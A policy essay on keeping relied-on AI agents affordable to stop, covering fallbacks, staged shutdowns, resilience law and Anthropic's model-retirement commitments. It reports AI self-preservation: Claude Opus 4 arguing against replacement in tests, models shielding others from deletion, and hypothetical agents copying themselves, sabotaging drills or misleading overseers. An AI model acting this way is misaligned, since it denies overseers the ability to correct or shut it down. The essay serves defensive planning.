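The bill does not yet give anyone any power. In late November, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its main sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, which should help.

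Officials with such a power would also need to know when to use it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and companies had no consistent way to pass warnings upwards. They recommend agreed warning criteria, reporting rules, whistleblower protection, and containment measures that people can use quickly and adapt. They also want developers to regularly practise escalating an alarm. The September failure at OpenAI is a good reason to include the halt in these drills, since a drill that ended when somebody acknowledged the alarm would have missed the problem.

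### When nobody gives the order

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Anyone was allowed to press the button, and doing so would have taken almost no effort.

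A chief executive whose hospital depends on its scheduling agent has much more reason to hesitate. In the earlier calculation, such a hospital had a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous agent that obeyed commands. A halt mechanism that never failed would raise this only to 32%, because the chief executive would give the order four times in ten. Every safeguard that requires an order has this limit, including a perfectly corrigible model.

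An automatic stop still depends on people, because somebody has to decide how sensitive to make it and whether to leave it on. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. The hospital could let a monitor like that halt the agent without asking anyone. But if a false alarm once a month left the wards without a rota for a day, the managers would soon make the monitor less sensitive or switch it off.

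Giving a public official the power to shut down the system helps if the hospital is ignoring harm to others, because the official doesn't run the hospital. But it doesn't make the wards better able to cope without the system. A Secretary of Homeland Security who could shut down a model used by thousands of hospitals would face the same choice as a hospital's chief executive, but for all of those hospitals at once.

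## Which safeguards keep a relied-on system affordable to stop?

The chief executive would be more willing to stop the scheduling agent if the hospital could cope without it. Seven measures would help, each by reducing a different part of the disruption that stopping it would cause.

| Measure | What it saves when the agent stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback | Operations the hospital would cancel for want of a rota | Covers only essential work |
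| Exit plan | Days spent working out who does what | May fail if nobody has tried it |
| Portable data and prompts | Rebuilding records and instructions for a replacement | No use without a replacement |
| Second supplier | Waiting for contracts and security approvals | May share the first supplier's flaw |
| Retained human skills | Hiring and training schedulers | Costs money every year |
| Limits on critical use | Harm on the wards where mistakes matter most | Gives up some of the agent's benefits |
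| Regular drills | Nothing directly, but they reveal costs nobody knew about | Disrupt work on the day |

A fallback can do less than the agent did. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going while an AI system is off. The required minimum would depend on the sector, and might be triaging patients, authorising payments or maintaining water supplies. The hospital might aim for safe staffing in emergency, intensive care and cardiac wards, and postpone routine operations. If the full job once took twelve schedulers, three might be enough for this, and the hospital could probably afford to keep them.

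The fallback also has to work without the agent's help. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records, which the agent can't alter, and practise restoring them. He would also require any equipment an agent controls to have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use. For the hospital, the cheapest fallback is a printed rota for the next two days, which would give the ward managers that long to find people.

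Portable data and a second supplier shorten the search for a replacement. The hospital could store its prompts and past rotas in a format that other agents can read. It could also let a second supplier's agent run one ward, so that the security approvals are already in place. After a government order took Fable 5 offline, the law firm Steptoe concluded that businesses shouldn't let anything critical depend on a single model.

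Limiting a system's use in critical work keeps it from becoming harder to stop. The hospital could let the agent plan outpatient clinics but not the cardiac ward. British financial firms are doing the opposite, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for their own. The most important systems made up only about 7% of the total, so a limit could apply to a small share of systems, but firms would probably also lose the most by giving up AI there.

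### What existing rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8*, the strategy must allow for a supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. Codekeeper's *What you need to build for your DORA Article 28 exit strategy* adds that firms must test their exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically. DORA sets no universal deadline for leaving a service. According to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, the practical test is whether a firm can leave without causing a longer outage than the dependent function can tolerate.

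DORA seems to cover AI agents, because RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists software and data analytics among the services DORA regulates. But a bank could apparently comply by planning to move from one AI supplier to another, even if nobody at the bank could do the work by hand. EU authorities also directly oversee 19 suppliers that they designated as critical in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data centre, network and financial technology companies.

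The EU Data Act gives customers in any sector a right to switch between data processing services. It has applied since September 2025 and covers software that a supplier runs for its customers, as Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime* explains. That description fits most hosted AI agents, although the switching provisions, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, don't mention AI models. Under those provisions, a supplier can demand at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if that is technically unfeasible. The supplier must keep the service running in the meantime, and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge for the switch.

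A customer can take its input and output data, which for the hospital should include its prompts and past rotas. The supplier can withhold its trade secrets and intellectual property, so the hospital couldn't take the model. The law therefore makes a replacement cheaper to set up, but the new model may still behave differently from the old one, and staff may still not know how to draw up a rota.

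The EU may also weaken these rights for some older contracts. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a proposed exemption for services that a supplier has largely adapted to one customer under a contract made before the rules applied. An agent built around one hospital's wards could qualify, and it would be unusually hard to replace. The Council and the Parliament still had different positions on the amendments in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

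Britain regulates suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, came under the regime on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Regulators can require these companies to test how they would handle disruption and to report incidents. The financial firms remain responsible for contingency planning (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026).

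None of the nine is primarily a developer of AI models, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to models. A parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), replied that an AI provider could qualify if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. That test doesn't cover whether customers could cope with stopping a service that works but has become dangerous.

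The hospital falls outside both DORA and the British regime. Perez finds that neither existing continuity law nor AI law requires institutions like it to be able to deliver essential services without AI. The American AI Kill Switch bill comes closest to such a requirement. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring several measures, including a way to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

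### Stopping in stages

Operators can't simply switch off a chemical plant. Perez explains that a refinery or reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators were trying to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance, and trained operators follow written procedures. Automatic controls shut valves when a reading crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical containment provide protection if those controls fail. In many plants, a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards a safe state.

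An agent can leave work half done in a similar way. Suppose the hospital's agent is swapping two nurses. It has told the cardiac nurse to go to an operating theatre, but hasn't yet told the theatre's nurse, who also has cardiac training, to take her place. An instant halt would leave the cardiac ward without a trained nurse, which is the hazard the chief executive wanted to end. A staged shutdown might go like this:

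1. Block the agent from changing the rota or sending messages.
2. Copy the current rota and the list of unfinished changes from a log that the agent can't edit.
3. Have a person complete or reverse each unfinished change.
4. Give every ward a rota for the next two days and somebody to call.
5. Close the agent's remaining accounts, cancel its queued tasks and shut down its program.
6. Check an hour later that nothing is still issuing rotas.

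The first step takes seconds and removes most of the agent's power to do harm. The others can take longer because people are doing the work. Letting the agent finish its own tasks would be easier, and is reasonable if the fault is a harmless bug. But an agent that might resist shouldn't have that extra time.

Perez also recommends a delay before some actions become irreversible, for example by holding a bank transfer before settlement. If the hospital held the agent's messages to nurses for ten minutes, staff could cancel a half-finished swap before anyone walked to the wrong ward. The delay would be dangerous in an emergency, so the hospital would need exceptions.

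When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order took effect immediately but allowed planes already in flight to land. Perez notes that the order set no date for the planes' return. Airlines could fly them again only after making specified corrections. The hospital's exit plan should likewise name who may restart the agent and what evidence they need. Otherwise, staff may restart it by evening just because the wards complain.

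Stopping a system can also disable something another safeguard relies on. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train, following the railway's instructions. No engine was then running to supply the air brakes, and too few hand brakes had been set to hold the train. It rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A hospital might have a similar hidden dependency, such as pharmacy software that uses the agent's rota to decide where to send drugs, and a drill is a good way to find it.

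### A day without the agent

In this invented example, an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims. Its managers think a serious fault, such as wrongly refusing thousands of claims, could cost the company $100 million, and that fixing or replacing a faulty agent would take 30 days. They switch the agent off for one day and have staff record everything that goes wrong. They then estimate how much each problem would cost the company in a real 30-day stop, and how much it would cost to fix.

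| What failed | Cost of a 30-day stop | Repair | Cost of repair per year | Cost of a stop after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff settled only 500 of the day's 2,000 claims | $6 million | Train more staff to settle urgent claims | $0.8 million | $2 million |
| Staff couldn't follow the agent's case notes | $3 million | Export the notes nightly in a standard format | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
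| Only the agent could release urgent payments | $2 million | Give two managers access | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Fraud checks stopped because they used the agent's output | $1 million | Keep a second supplier's model ready | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **$12 million** | | **$1.2 million** | **$3 million** |

The stopping threshold is the cost of a stop divided by the possible harm. Before the repairs, the insurer would stop the agent only if it thought the chance of harm was above 12%. The threshold is now 3%, so a warning of an 8% chance would persuade the insurer to stop the agent.

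The repairs are worth $1.2 million a year only if the insurer would use them often enough. Suppose it expects an 8% warning once every ten years. Leaving the agent on would then mean an expected loss of $8 million, while stopping it with the repairs in place costs $3 million. The repairs therefore save $5 million per decade, or $0.5 million a year, which doesn't cover their cost. But they also help when the insurer has no choice, for example because the supplier has withdrawn the model. If it loses the agent that way for 30 days once a decade, the repairs save another $9 million, or $0.9 million a year. That brings the total to $1.4 million a year, which is more than they cost. Even an insurer unconvinced by this estimate should give the two managers access to payments, since that alone lowers the threshold to 10% for almost no money.

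A one-day drill can't show how well staff would cope with a longer stoppage. They may manage for a day but be exhausted by the third week, although they may also get faster with practice. Some tasks come up only at the end of the month. The insurer could learn more from a longer drill in one office. A hospital should start with a single low-risk ward and keep the agent ready to resume work, so that the drill doesn't endanger patients.

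Drills also give people practice in deciding to stop. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, even though the rules require them to go around and try again. He also gives a more encouraging example from Boston, where the transit authority responded to the man's death on the station escalator with a campaign reminding passengers to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but drills should produce this kind of response.

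### Where the safeguards conflict

Some measures that make a system easier to do without also make it harder to stop if it resists. Backup copies are the clearest example. Suppose a halt command stops any one copy 95% of the time. If a hospital runs three copies and the failures are independent, the command stops all three only about 86% of the time.

Resilience rules can encourage a supplier to run its service in more places, since doing so can reassure a regulator who worries about outages. Wraight reports that Form3 runs its payment services across several cloud providers. That is a sensible way to keep payments moving, but using several clouds would give a resisting agent more places to run. The hospital could instead keep its spare copy switched off until a person starts it, and accept a short interruption. A fallback that uses people or older software adds no copies of the system.

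The Pentagon's six-month phase-out gave analysts time to adapt, but a resisting system could use such a period to copy itself or make its replacement look bad. The Data Act's requirement to keep a service running during a switch could also prolong the danger if the service itself is the hazard. As a compromise, the hospital could limit the agent to suggesting rotas from the first day, while people take over. But an agent that resists replacement could still give misleading advice. If managers have good reason to suspect this, they should stop it at once and fall back on the minimum service. The three schedulers are therefore worth keeping even if the hospital expects ordinary transitions to be slow and orderly.

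A second supplier may have the same flaw as the first, perhaps because both agents use the same underlying model or learned from similar data. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) covers an earlier British survey in which the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of third-party models. Suppose switching to a second agent would cost the hospital $1 million, while doing without any agent would cost $10 million. If there is a 20% chance that both agents have the flaw, the expected cost of stopping the first agent is $2.8 million, nearly three times the $1 million the hospital would have budgeted. The hospital could reduce that chance by choosing an agent built on a different model and testing it for the first agent's known faults. It shouldn't rely on the second agent to help retire the first, since in experiments some models have protected others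 from deletion.

Portable prompts and records have a similar drawback, because an agent that can export them itself has much of what it needs to resume work elsewhere. People should therefore control the export. They should also hide the dates of drills from the agent, which could otherwise prepare for a drill or sabotage it to discourage people from holding more.

Wiping an agent's memory and records would make it harder for anyone to restart it, but would also destroy information that the hospital needs to repair the damage and set up a replacement. Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch bill is the only American proposal to require companies to preserve a model's weights and activity records when the government orders a stop. Keeping a secure copy that no agent can reach is better than wiping everything, although somebody could still steal the copy or give in to pressure to run it again.

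### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

Anthropic has adopted a policy that addresses both resistance and dependence when it retires a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, the company promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model about its development and use and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

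The first reason Anthropic gives is safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical ways of resisting, but misbehaved when it had no other option. Anthropic also wants to limit the loss to users who value a particular model, preserve old models for research, and allow for the possibility that models have interests of their own.

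Keeping the weights might make a model less likely to resist if its goal is to avoid permanent deletion. It does much less if the goal is to finish a job, because a scheduling agent can't fill operating theatres while it is in storage. In Google DeepMind's maths task, models complied just as reliably when they expected to be wiped, so deletion may not have mattered to them. Anthropic's announcement cites no test of whether its promise changes a model's behaviour. The interviews could help if models misbehave mainly because they have no acceptable way to object, but that is also untested.

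Stored weights don't help users unless Anthropic runs the model again, and the company says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the commitment to preserve weights but wanted practical ways for people to keep using older models. Anthropic has since tried this with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but left available to all paying users of its app and to developers on request, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It hasn't committed to doing the same for other models.

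Continued access makes retirement painless for people attached to Opus 3, largely because the model is still running. This is fine for an old model that nobody considers dangerous, but a company couldn't offer it for a model with a serious hazard, and users who had come to expect it might object more strongly when they lost access. It would be safer to offer guidance on moving to another model every time. Anthropic published a pilot version of such guidance after Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked, in its retirement interview, for more support for users attached to particular models.

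Opus 3 asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review each essay before posting it and can veto it, but don't edit it. There is no sign that Opus 3 has used the newsletter to campaign against its retirement. But a popular model with a public platform could gain supporters who would oppose a later attempt to switch it off, so developers should be much more reluctant to give one to a model whose goals they don't trust.
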